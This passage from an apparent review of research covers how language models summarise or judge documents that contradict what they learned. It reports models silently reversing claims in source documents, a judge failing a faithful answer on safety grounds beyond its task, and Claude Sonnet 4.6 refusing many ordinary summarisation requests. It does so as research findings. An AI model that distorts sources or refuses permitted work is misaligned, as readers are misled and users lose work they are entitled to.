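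One control helps to show that a judge's own knowledge affects its scoring. When a judge's answer to a question differed from the original reference, the researchers used that answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap on NQ-Open then nearly disappeared, so changing the reference does not in itself confuse the judges. The control does not rule out that absurd swapped references contribute to the gap, since a judge's own answers are usually sensible.

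The pattern across datasets also fits the explanation that judges rely on their own knowledge. GPT-4o's answers differed from the original reference on 96 SciQ questions, compared with 327 on NQ-Open and 355 on PopQA, so it agreed with the original most often on SciQ. Swapping the reference also harmed judging the most on that dataset. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Judges may therefore handle an article about a new officeholder better than one that contradicts basic science, although the study did not test articles.

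The fame of the replacement mattered too. Lee and colleagues swapped in the 50 people from PopQA with the most Wikipedia views and the 50 with the fewest. Every judge had a larger accuracy gap with the famous names, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*. This complicates the design of edited documents, since obscure replacements may be easier for the judge but may also be harder for the summariser simply because they are rare.

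Larger models were not reliably better. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B. In the comparisons the study allows, models trained to reason before answering did better. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B fell to 49.3% and its reasoning version to 85.2%. Lee and colleagues describe substantial drops for all judges, but GPT-5's largest drop on any dataset was 2.8 points.

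Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. It reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets but increased it for random swaps on three of them. On SciQ, the gap for random swaps rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which this prompt had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model drew on its own knowledge in its written reasoning. For Mowgli, the judge wrote that the candidate answer repeated an "incorrect entity" and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

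A direct instruction to use only the reference worked better, but it left a gap of 34.1 points on SciQ, where worked examples with swapped references hardly helped.

### From answers to summaries

Lee and colleagues caution that their results do not establish the same failure in summarisation. Their judges saw a question that asked directly about a well-known fact, and the false reference was often a bare name with no supporting text. A judge of summaries sees a whole document, which may be easier to accept if it is coherent. The wording of the task also differs, since "Is this answer correct?" is more directly about truth than "Does the document support this summary?"

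A wrong name is easier to miss in a long summary than in a one-sentence answer. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that GPT-4o-mini graded summaries less reliably when the source contradicted what the model had learned.

Sun and colleagues tested the grading of free-text answers about passages, which is closer to grading summaries. GPT-4o and two human annotators labelled 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90 between the humans and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each human.

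In one disagreement, the question was whether a toothache could be treated at home without seeing a dentist. According to the passage, it could, using sandpaper on the decayed part of the tooth and a few drops of motor oil. The model's answer repeated this advice. The reference answer was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the methods were dangerous. A reader would probably want that warning, but the judge's task was not to assess safety. Its verdict may reflect safety training as much as factual knowledge.

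The difference in kappa comes from very few answers. If chance agreement were 40%, the two values would correspond to about 47 and 44 matching labels out of 50. Sun and colleagues had also chosen the grading prompt that agreed best with their annotators, so 0.79 may overstate the agreement. They do not give separate error rates for passages that agreed with GPT-4o's knowledge and passages that contradicted it, so the experiment shows that the bias occurs in passage-based grading but not how often. Because of this problem, they used multiple-choice questions in their main tests.

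They also warn that newer models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 handled conflict poorly in their other tasks. However, they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's small accuracy gaps in the swapped-reference study suggest that newer models may not be worse. It is still unclear how a current model would grade summaries.

A judge can also rely too heavily on the text it receives. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether answers about internet standards cited documents that newer ones had replaced. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When they added an incomplete record that listed the old documents as still in force, it caught one. The number Claude Opus 4.5 caught dropped from 17 to nine. The conflict was between two supplied sources, not between a source and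 the model's memory, but it shows why we cannot assume a judge will always favour what it already knows.

### Metrics that are not prompted judges

A direct test of a consistency metric would compare its scores for summaries of false documents with human labels. No such test has turned up for QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore or HHEM, though one may exist. Vectara's example about Paris and Berlin is a single pair of sentences. Song and colleagues applied QuestEval to thousands of edited articles, but they used it to measure summarisers and did not check whether it worked equally well on edited and original articles.

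QuestEval might score these summaries wrongly because it depends on a question-answering model, and Longpre and colleagues found that such models sometimes gave the original answer instead of the substitute in the passage. If QuestEval's model did this for the Olympics article, it would answer "London". A summary that followed the article and said "Madrid" would then get no credit for that question, while one that restored "London" from memory would get full credit.

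SummaC relies on natural language inference, which tests whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). The evidence of bias in this task comes from large language models. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias", a tendency to affirm a hypothesis that the training data probably contained, regardless of the premise. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails that geysers are found there, but the reverse does not hold, because a place can have only a few geysers. A biased model would judge each direction by whether the hypothesis probably appeared in its training data.

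A model that confuses truth with entailment can do well on a test if the familiar hypotheses happen to be the entailed ones. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a significant drop in performance when familiarity and entailment disagree. It also argues that this bias does harm only when the model has not learned the premise as true. Whatever follows from a true premise is also true, so the model will often be right by luck. If the same holds for summaries, validation on ordinary news would largely hide a bias that false documents would expose. The paper's remedy is to use only premises that the model accepts as true, which does not help with scoring false documents.

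These two studies did not test the smaller, specially trained models inside SummaC. The 2023 paper only speculates that earlier supervised models might have a similar bias. An older reason for concern comes from *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019), which discusses datasets in which a model can do better than chance by looking at the hypothesis alone. A metric that had learned such shortcuts would partly ignore the article, though it would not necessarily favour true statements.

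Detectors trained on altered summaries may learn to flag statements that sound false. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied rules to alter sentences from source documents, then trained a model to judge whether each altered sentence was still consistent with its document. This method changes the claim and not the document, so the inconsistent claims will often be false and the consistent ones true. A detector trained this way could wrongly flag a faithful summary of an edited article, because the summary repeats the article's false statements.

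*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021) proposes a metric designed to remove the effect of the "language prior", meaning what a language model would predict for the summary regardless of the source document. In principle, this should help with false documents. In the reported experiments, the metric agreed better with human judgements on three public summarisation datasets, but good results on ordinary articles cannot show that it removes the bias when a document contradicts the model's prior.

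### Checks for a sound study

The most important check is to have people label summaries of both true and false documents. The annotators should follow the strict definition of factual consistency and know that some documents are deliberately false. The sample needs enough faithful and unfaithful summaries in each condition to estimate *r* and *s* separately. If the true value of *r* is about 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 faithful summaries of false documents. With 50 summaries, the margin is about eight points.

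With these estimates, a researcher can correct a biased score by rearranging the earlier formula:

C = (measured C − s) / (1 − r − s).

For the judge that failed 20 of the 80 faithful summaries, *r* is 0.25 and *s* is 0, so the correction raises the measured 60% to the true 80%. The correction becomes unstable when *r* and *s* add up to nearly 1, as they do for GPT-4o on SciQ, and a judge like that needs replacing.

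A high overall agreement figure is not enough to show that a judge scores summaries of false documents accurately. Zahraei and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B to grade summaries and report a kappa of 0.952 for whether each summary was acceptable. In the swapped-reference study, the accuracy of a model of the same name and size fell from 95.0% to 45.7% on SciQ with random swaps. Grading a summary with a detailed rubric is a different task, and the high kappa is good evidence that the judge did much better at it. But suppose that the kappa compares the judge with human labels, that half of the labelled summaries are of false documents, and that 75% of these and 95% of the rest are acceptable. If the judge's only errors were to fail faithful summaries of false documents, it could still reach a kappa of 0.952 while overstating the gap between the two groups by about 2.5 points. An error of that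 size would matter if the gap were four points, though hardly at all if it were 30.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, show how to report a judge's errors separately for true and false inputs. They had models turn structured facts into sentences, then compared human and automatic scores for 648 outputs on a scale of 1 to 5. Their main judge, Kimi K3, scored outputs from true facts 0.35 points higher than the humans did, and outputs from false facts only 0.16 points higher. Even if humans scored both groups equally, the judge's scores would therefore be 0.19 points lower for false facts.

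Labels used to tune the grading prompt should not also be used to validate it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another judge in the same study, weighted kappa was 0.555 on the sample used for tuning and 0.350 on 108 new outputs. Telling the judge which inputs were false made DeepSeek grade more generously but lowered its agreement with the humans, and had little effect on Kimi.

Using a second judge can reveal problems that are not apparent with only one. Kochelka and colleagues got quite different estimates of the conflict effect from two judges scoring the same outputs. Disagreement between judges is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of its absence, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. It helps to choose judges from different model families and have a person review the cases on which they disagree.

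Asking the judge for reasons also helps. Shah and colleagues gave a judge credit for catching an outdated citation only if it named the right document and gave the right reason. For summaries, a judge could quote the passage in the document that a rejected claim contradicts. Verdicts like the one on the toothache answer would then be easy to spot, because the reason given there was about harm rather than the passage.

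It also helps to run the judge without the document. If its verdicts stay much the same, it is probably not relying on the document. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to check claims with no evidence supplied, and it still reached a verdict on about half of them.

When the edit replaces one name with another, the best safeguard is a simple text search for both names in each summary, because a search has no knowledge of its own to interfere with the scoring. If only the new name appears, the model has probably followed the document, and if only the original appears, it has probably reverted to memory. Summaries that contain both or neither need a human reader, because some will be harmless paraphrases and others will be errors like the shopping centre that moved from Cherry Island to Londonderry. The search cannot detect when a summary has weakened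 "confirmed" to "alleged", and it is little use when the false claim is a whole finding instead of a name, so those cases still need human labels.

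## Paired-document experiments on current language models

In a paired-document experiment, researchers give a model the same task on two versions of an input, one that agrees with what the model learned and one that contradicts it. This measures the conflict gap directly. Three recent studies do this with large language models. Depending on the study and the model, a contradiction makes hardly any difference or lowers performance by more than 30 percentage points.

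### Summaries of true and false claims

Zahraei and colleagues tested summaries with their FAITHCONFLICT dataset, which contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents average 264 words, and both documents in a pair use the same template. Each presents one claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions and states it in three places. In one pair, the confirming document reports that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the opposing document reports the reverse.

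They asked 22 checkpoints for a one-sentence summary. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and some of these came from different stages of the same model's training. The table gives the percentage of acceptable summaries for the 13 fully trained models. "8B" means 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Confirming documents | Opposing documents | Conflict gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1 | 89.9 | 7.2 |
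| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 96.4 | 73.2 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 98.4 | 86.8 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 96.9 | 75.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 13.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 96.7 | 82.4 | 14.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.2 | 75.1 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 |
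| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 |

Every model scored near the ceiling on confirming documents, so the gaps do not come from a general inability to summarise this kind of text. The smallest gap among the 22 checkpoints was 3.8 points, from early in the training of Tulu-3 8B, and even that was statistically significant.

The confirming documents also provide a consistency score for the same models, which most conflict studies lack. Across all 22 checkpoints, the correlation between that score and the conflict gap, calculated from the published rates, is close to zero (−0.07). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same consistency score, but Claude's gap is twice as large.

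The estimate is imprecise. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.36, and the true uncertainty is greater because many of the checkpoints are versions of the same model. The scores also range only from 94.5% to 99.3%, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Among the 13 finished models the correlation is −0.16, and without Claude it is −0.45. More consistent models may therefore have somewhat smaller gaps, but a score of 99% does not rule out a large one.

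Short templates that repeat one claim differ from ordinary summarisation benchmarks. Zahraei and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks cannot detect the problem, and that a model could achieve top scores on them "while rewriting documents it disagrees with". They base this on the design of eight earlier datasets, including FRANK, AggreFact and FaithBench, rather than on XSum or CNN/DailyMail scores for the models they tested. The argument is sound in that a test without opposing documents cannot measure the gap directly, but comparing designs does not show whether benchmark scores correlate with the gap.

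### Model size and training stage

In all five families with two sizes, the larger finished model has the larger gap. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful to documents they disagree with. There are exceptions across families, such as DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than Tulu-3 8B but has a smaller gap.

Training stage seems to matter more than model size. Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 have public checkpoints from three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers; DPO, the preference training used in Context-DPO; and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Each cell below gives the rate on confirming documents, followed by the gap.

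| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 95.9%, gap 6.3 | 96.2%, gap 26.1 | 96.4%, gap 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 97.1%, gap 4.2 | 96.7%, gap 31.2 | 96.6%, gap 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 99.3%, gap 5.0 | 98.1%, gap 11.3 | 98.4%, gap 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 98.9%, gap 12.3 | 96.6%, gap 24.7 | 96.9%, gap 21.0 |

After SFT, the gap was smaller in the larger Tulu-3 model, so size alone does not produce the effect. From the SFT version of the 70B model to the final one, the gap grew by 27 points, while the rate on confirming documents changed by only half a point. A developer who tested only documents that agree with the model would have seen almost no change.

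Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn this behaviour from preference data that treat faithful summaries of harmful claims as bad answers. To test the role of safety training, they trained Llama-3.1 8B twice with the Tulu-3 process, with and without the safety-related examples. Removing those examples lowered the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, but the gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety-related documents and got slightly worse on factual and mathematical ones. The safety examples therefore explain part of the gap on safety-related documents but little of the gap on other documents.

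Changing the preferences had a much larger effect. When the researchers rebuilt the DPO data so that faithful summaries of opposing documents were the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Song and colleagues got a similar result with PEGASUS, whose gap on XSum fell by about half after they trained it on edited articles.

### Safety-related and factual conflict

The size of the gap depended on the type of claim. Averaged over the 22 checkpoints, it was 30.7 points for safety-related claims, such as "vaccines alter human DNA", 16.8 points for factual and mathematical claims, and −0.4 points for contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis. Safety-related pairs make up 41% of the dataset but contribute about three-quarters of the average gap.

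A model may correctly read a dangerous or bigoted claim in a document and still decline to repeat it. The model has then failed to report the source, but this does not show that stored facts displaced what it read. The paired claims also differ in more than truth. In one pair, the confirming claim is that followers of every religion vary widely, and the opposing claim is that Muslims are criminal and dangerous. Because the opposing claim is both false and offensive, we cannot determine from the comparison which of these the model responded to.

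The 16.8-point figure is more relevant to this question, although 196 of its 248 pairs are about mathematics. A typical opposing document reports that the integral of x³ is x⁴ + C, when it should be x⁴/4 + C. A model can work out the right answer to such a problem, but it cannot work out the name of a new president. When asked to reason before summarising, GPT-4o solved the problem and reported its own answer for 18% of the opposing mathematical documents. Only 52 pairs concern other facts, some as basic as the Earth's orbit.

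The gap nearly disappears for contested claims, even though they use the same kinds of template as the rest, so the templates alone do not cause it. A firm belief seems to be necessary for the gap to appear.

### What counts as unfaithful

The judge accepts only summaries that report the claim at full strength, so hedged summaries and refusals count as failures. The table shows how three checkpoints handled opposing documents, as percentages of all 940.

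| Result | Tulu-3 70B after SFT | Tulu-3 70B after DPO | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 92.9 | 65.5 | 78.6 |
| Claim weakened | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Claim labelled false, or followed by a correction | 0.8 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Claim silently reversed | 2.8 | 23.9 | 8.2 |

A silent reversal is the most serious result because it leads the reader to believe the opposite of what the document says. Most of the increase in Tulu-3's failures after DPO came from these reversals.

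The rule on hedging is debatable because it counts a summary as unfaithful even if the summary keeps the claim but adds "according to the document". Such attribution is normal in journalism, and the source supports the sentence, so many consistency metrics would probably pass it. If hedged summaries counted as faithful, GPT-4o's gap would fall from 20.5 to 14.9 points.

Refusals matter most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which declined to summarise 19.4% of the opposing documents. About 83% of the summaries it did write were acceptable, so excluding refusals would put its gap near 16 points, below GPT-4o's 20. The documents it refused were presumably among the hardest, so this figure understates its gap. Claude has the largest gap when refusals count as failures, but about half of that gap comes from the refusals, which any reader would notice.

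Claude's results also depended heavily on the prompt. When it had to reason before summarising, its success rate fell from 99.0% to 42.4% on confirming documents and from 66.7% to 10.3% on opposing ones. The gap stayed at 32 points, although the model now failed on most documents of both kinds. It often described a document as satire, fiction or a thought experiment. The templates may have caused this, since a large study announcing that the Earth orbits the Sun is odd even though the claim is true.

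The judge, Qwen-2.5 32B, did well in validation. Five people labelled 100 randomly chosen outputs without seeing the judge's labels. Zahraei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.952 for agreement among these five people on whether an output was acceptable. Their majority verdict matched the judge's on all 100 outputs, and on 99 when they used the full set of eight labels.

A sample of 100 outputs is too small to rule out a modest bias in the judge. If 40 of the outputs were faithful summaries of opposing documents, a judge that wrongly failed 7% of such summaries would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on those 40. That error rate would add roughly six points to a gap, enough to account for most of Llama-3.1 8B's but only a small part of Claude's. The human annotators followed the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement does not show whether hedges should count as failures.

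### Turning data into sentences

Kochelka and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They gave models a list of facts instead of a document and asked them to turn it into one or a few natural sentences. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as a battle, "date" and a year. The facts came from a set of questions about local Czech and Slovak matters. The researchers made counterfactual versions by randomly swapping subjects and objects for others of the same type, and fictional versions with invented names.

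Nine open-weight models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The main judge, Kimi K3, scored how faithful their writing was to the facts from 1 to 5. The table covers the 912 items that have all three versions. The large models have more than 100 billion parameters, and the small ones include a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
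|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, the overall difference between factual and counterfactual inputs was 0.049 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only other judge that scored every output, gave a difference of 0.177 points.

To decide which judge to trust, the researchers compared both with their own scores, which they had given without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models that wrote the outputs. On the 108 outputs not used to tune the judge's prompt, Kimi's weighted kappa was 0.711, about twice DeepSeek's. Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.755, but was too expensive to run on all 102,492 outputs. The human scores are limited because each output has a single agreed score instead of several independent ones, and because none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian,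 so they relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak.

Even Kimi is not accurate enough to measure such a small effect. Its bias of 0.19 points in favour of factual outputs is nearly four times the penalty found in its scores. It would not be justified to subtract this bias and conclude that models are slightly more faithful to false facts than to true ones, because the researchers deliberately included many poor outputs in the human sample. In the full set, both judges gave 70% of outputs the maximum score, which leaves less room for this bias. The safest reading is that the average penalty is small and may be zero.

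As in *MemoReason*, invented names help to separate the effect of conflict from that of unfamiliarity. The score for fictional inputs fell by 0.030, so only the remaining 0.019 can reasonably be attributed to conflict. The results for the small models are consistent with this. These models had the largest penalty of the three groups, although their accuracy in classifying inputs as factual, fictional or counterfactual was 33% to 36%, about the same as guessing. They probably wrote less well about unusual combinations of names, whether or not they had learned the facts.

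In some outputs, memory did override the input. When the input gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because it was before his birth. Such errors were too rare to change the averages much. A stricter prompt, which told the models to treat every input as authoritative, changed the average score by only 0.012 points.

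### Copying a sentence and answering a question

Experiments by Sun and colleagues help explain how conflict can have either a large or a negligible effect. The researchers used the same passages for several tasks. In one, the model copied the sentence that answered a question. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question from the passage alone, explaining its reasoning first. They took plausible contradictions from existing passages and had GPT-4o rewrite passages to create implausible ones.

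The table gives results for the five open-weight models. Copying scores are F1, the measure of shared words, and answering scores are accuracy. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Copying: agrees | Copying: plausible conflict | Copying: implausible conflict | Answering: agrees | Answering: plausible conflict | Answering: implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
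| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Conflict did little harm to copying, and all five models copied better from the implausible passages. Sun and colleagues suggest that an absurd answer is easier to find in the text. Conflict made every model worse at answering from the passage. Sun and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's drop of about 31 points between agreeing and implausible passages as the largest of the six models they tested. In the table, however, Qwen2.5-7B fell by 36 points and Qwen2.5-14B by 46.

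Qwen2.5-14B was 31 points more accurate than OLMo2-7B when passages agreed with the models' beliefs, but 14 points less accurate when passages contained implausible contradictions. The comparison is rough because each model was tested only on questions where it had a consistent belief, which left 4,250 questions for Qwen2.5-14B and 177 for OLMo2-7B.

In a further check on three of the models, the researchers kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly from the agreeing passage, so its baseline accuracy was 100%. With implausible passages, accuracy on the same questions fell to 51% for Mistral-7B, 62% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78% for OLMo2-7B. Longpre and colleagues had found the same kind of failure in much older models.

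Copying resembles the extractive summaries common in CNN/DailyMail, and answering is closer to the rewording that XSum requires. If the comparison holds, conflict should harm reworded summaries more, which fits the larger gaps that Song and colleagues measured on XSum. The support is indirect because Sun and colleagues did not test summaries, and they scored copying by word overlap, which gives partial credit for a nearly correct sentence, but answering by multiple choice, which gives none.

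Copying may offer less protection when the content is sensitive. Zahraei and colleagues also asked models to extract each study's conclusion in the document's own language. As expected, most open-weight models had their smallest gaps on this task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Copying does not help if the model declines to pass on the claim, as Claude often did when summarising.

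### Why the results differ

| | Zahraei and colleagues | Kochelka and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Strong, on well-known claims | Weak, on obscure local facts | Tested separately for each model |
| Edit | False claim in a fixed template | Random swaps of the same type | Opposing passage, real or rewritten by GPT-4o |
| Task | One-sentence summary | Sentences from listed facts | Copying or multiple choice |
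| Score | Share of acceptable summaries | Average from 1 to 5 | Word overlap or accuracy |
| Effect of conflict | 3.8 to 32.3 points | 0.049 on the five-point scale | Little on copying, about 31 points on GPT-5.2's answers |

The different scales account for some of the apparent disagreement. If each additional failure lowered an output's score by all four available points, a penalty of 0.049 would mean about 1% more failures. If each lowered it by only one point, it would mean about 5% more. Under DeepSeek's scores, the same calculation gives 4% to 18%. Kimi's range of 1% to 5% overlaps with the smallest gaps in FAITHCONFLICT but is far below its average gap of 16.8 points for factual and mathematical claims.

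The strength of the models' prior beliefs is a likely cause of the remaining difference. Even the best model in the Czech and Slovak study, gpt-oss-120b, classified only 54% of inputs correctly, so many counterfactual inputs probably didn't conflict with a strong prior belief. The near-zero gap on contested claims in FAITHCONFLICT supports this explanation.

It cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, the large models' average faithfulness was 4.92 when they classified an input as counterfactual and 4.94 when they classified it as factual. Some of those classifications may have been guesses, but the models' faithfulness seems to have depended little on how they classified the input.

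The task probably explains why. A model that turns listed facts into sentences has to include every name and date, which is close to copying. To write a one-sentence summary, it has to select the main point and put it into words. The effect of instructions fits this explanation. Telling the models to accept every fact changed almost nothing in the data-to-text study, where there was little to correct. In FAITHCONFLICT, an instruction to report only what the document states raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to opposing documents by 17.5 points, but four of the 15 models tested became less faithful. Gemma-3 12B was one of them, because the instruction also stopped it from adding the separate disclaimers that the judge accepts.

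The studies also tested different models, so we can't isolate the effect of the task. Kochelka and colleagues used newer families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, while FAITHCONFLICT covers Gemma-3 and Llama-3.1. The newer models may follow their input more closely. Running the same models on both datasets would test this. It would also update the evidence, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were old when Zahraei and colleagues queried them in May 2026.

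The risk in news summaries should therefore depend on the article. Writing a short, reworded summary of a report that contradicts something widely known resembles the tests that found large gaps. Summarising an article full of names that rarely appear in the model's training data is closer to the tests on Czech and Slovak data, and the greater risk there may be ordinary errors with unfamiliar material.

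## Conflicts that arise without editing the document

Most of the results so far come from documents that researchers wrote or altered. In ordinary use, a conflict arises because the facts have changed since the model was trained, because a fact is unusual, or because the document's author is wrong. These conflicts are harder to study because a real article has no second version that differs only in whether it agrees with the model.

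### News from after the training data

Cheang and colleagues built TempoSum, a test that uses real news articles from the BBC and CNN. They collected facts from Wikidata about political offices that changed after 2019. They kept an article only if it contained both halves of such a fact, for example "Joe Biden" and "President of the United States", and its reference summary contained at least one half. The model's input should therefore have included the current information. The later articles date from 2020 to 2022, and the comparison articles come from the years that XSum and CNN/DailyMail cover.

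Four of the researchers checked summaries of 150 articles from each of the four sets, with two people checking each summary. They called an unsupported detail outdated if it had been true before the article appeared. For the later articles, the table gives the percentage of summaries that contain any unsupported detail and the percentage that contain an outdated one. All three models are versions of PEGASUS, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

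| Model | BBC: any | BBC: outdated | CNN: any | CNN: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.1 | 39.8 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| Contrastive training (CLIFF) | 41.7 | 25.0 | 18.1 | 6.3 |
| Copying of names (SpanCopy) | 61.1 | 44.4 | 40.9 | 3.9 |

Depending on the model, outdated details were about four to eleven times as common in summaries of BBC articles as in summaries of CNN articles. The models for BBC articles were trained on XSum, whose reference summaries often add details that the article lacks. One 2020 article about the lockdown mentioned "the prime minister" and Boris Johnson, but plain PEGASUS wrote that Prime Minister David Cameron had defended the government's response to the coronavirus. A model without pre-training produced outdated details in 33.3% of its BBC summaries. It could have learned them only from XSum, so outdated knowledge can also come from fine-tuning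 data.

On ordinary CNN articles, 6.1% of summaries from the contrastively trained model contained an unsupported detail, compared with 7.9% from PEGASUS with plain fine-tuning. On later articles, the contrastively trained model produced such summaries more often than the plain one. If C is the share of summaries without unsupported details, the conflict gap was 12.0 points for contrastive training, about five times the 2.3 points for plain fine-tuning.

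This is the most direct evidence from real articles on whether consistency predicts conflict handling, but the counts are small. The published percentages correspond to 114 ordinary and 127 later CNN articles, which suggests that Cheang and colleagues counted only the summaries on which both annotators agreed. On those totals, contrastive training led to seven faulty summaries instead of nine on ordinary articles, but 23 instead of 13 on later ones. If we treat these as independent samples, a difference this large between the two gaps would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

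Most of the extra errors did not involve outdated details. Contrastive training produced ten more faulty summaries of later CNN articles than plain fine-tuning, but only three more with outdated details. The copying method produced four times as many faulty summaries as plain PEGASUS, but the same number with outdated details. Articles from 2020 to 2022 also covered unfamiliar events such as the pandemic, so a fall in consistency on later news can reflect both knowledge conflicts and unfamiliar topics. Counting outdated details separately helps to distinguish the two.

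The BBC results also differ from those on edited articles. Contrastive training cut the share of summaries with outdated details from 39.8% to 25.0%, whereas Song and colleagues found that it barely narrowed the conflict gap on edited XSum articles. One possible reason is that an article with a swapped name still contains clues to the original name, while a real report on Johnson's government would contain no such clues. The measures were different too, since Song and colleagues used QuestEval instead of human labels.

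Cheang and colleagues also tested whether automatic metrics agreed with the human labels. FactCC is the detector that Kryściński and colleagues trained on altered sentences, and QAFactEval compares answers to questions, much as QuestEval does. The table gives the metrics' rank correlations with the human labels.

| Metric | BBC: ordinary | BBC: later | CNN: ordinary | CNN: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
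| FactCC | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| QAFactEval | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Agreement was weak in all four comparisons, but fell on later articles in only one. These metrics were therefore poor guides to consistency on this material, whether or not the article contained new facts. The correlations cover all kinds of error, so they do not show how well the metrics detect outdated details.

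This kind of test becomes outdated as models are trained on newer text. Articles from 2020 to 2022 predate the training cutoffs of current models, which may have learned the facts that were new to PEGASUS. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on more recent text must be tested on later articles, so anyone repeating the study would have to collect articles published after each model's cutoff date.

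### Unusual facts about people

A document can also conflict with a general expectation. Most people called Naoki Tsukahara are Japanese, but a French athlete could have that name. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, examined what summarisers do in such cases. They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, all of which state the person's nationality, and replaced each person's name with the name of someone from another country.

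Ladhak and colleagues replaced the names in biographies, although an edited biography is closer to an unusual true story than to a false one. When they changed "Antoine Richard" to "Naoki Tsukahara" in the biography of a French sprinter, a BART model trained on XSum wrote that the athlete was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The biography mentioned neither Tokyo nor his parents. The researchers sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries and counted an error whenever a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

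BART made this error in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names inserted, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. The rate also depended on the rest of the biography. With a French name, it was 5% in American biographies and 51% in Japanese ones.

To find out whether the model was recalling particular people, the researchers inserted names from outside Wikipedia. The pattern remained, with error rates of 32% for Vietnamese names and 26% for Chinese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French ones. They also gave the pre-trained models a person's name and had them complete a sentence about that person's country of citizenship. The more accurately BART identified names from a country, the more errors the summaries tended to contain for that country, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The model overrode the text mostly because it associated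 names with countries, and this association can produce errors about people it has never encountered.

The only ordinary benchmark score in the study is ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that rewards shared words in the same order, so the study has no consistency score to compare with these errors. "Copied length" in the table measures the length of the passages a summary copies directly from its source. Adapters are small extra layers that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

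| Model trained on XSum | ROUGE-L | Copied length | Errors, Asian names | Errors, all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
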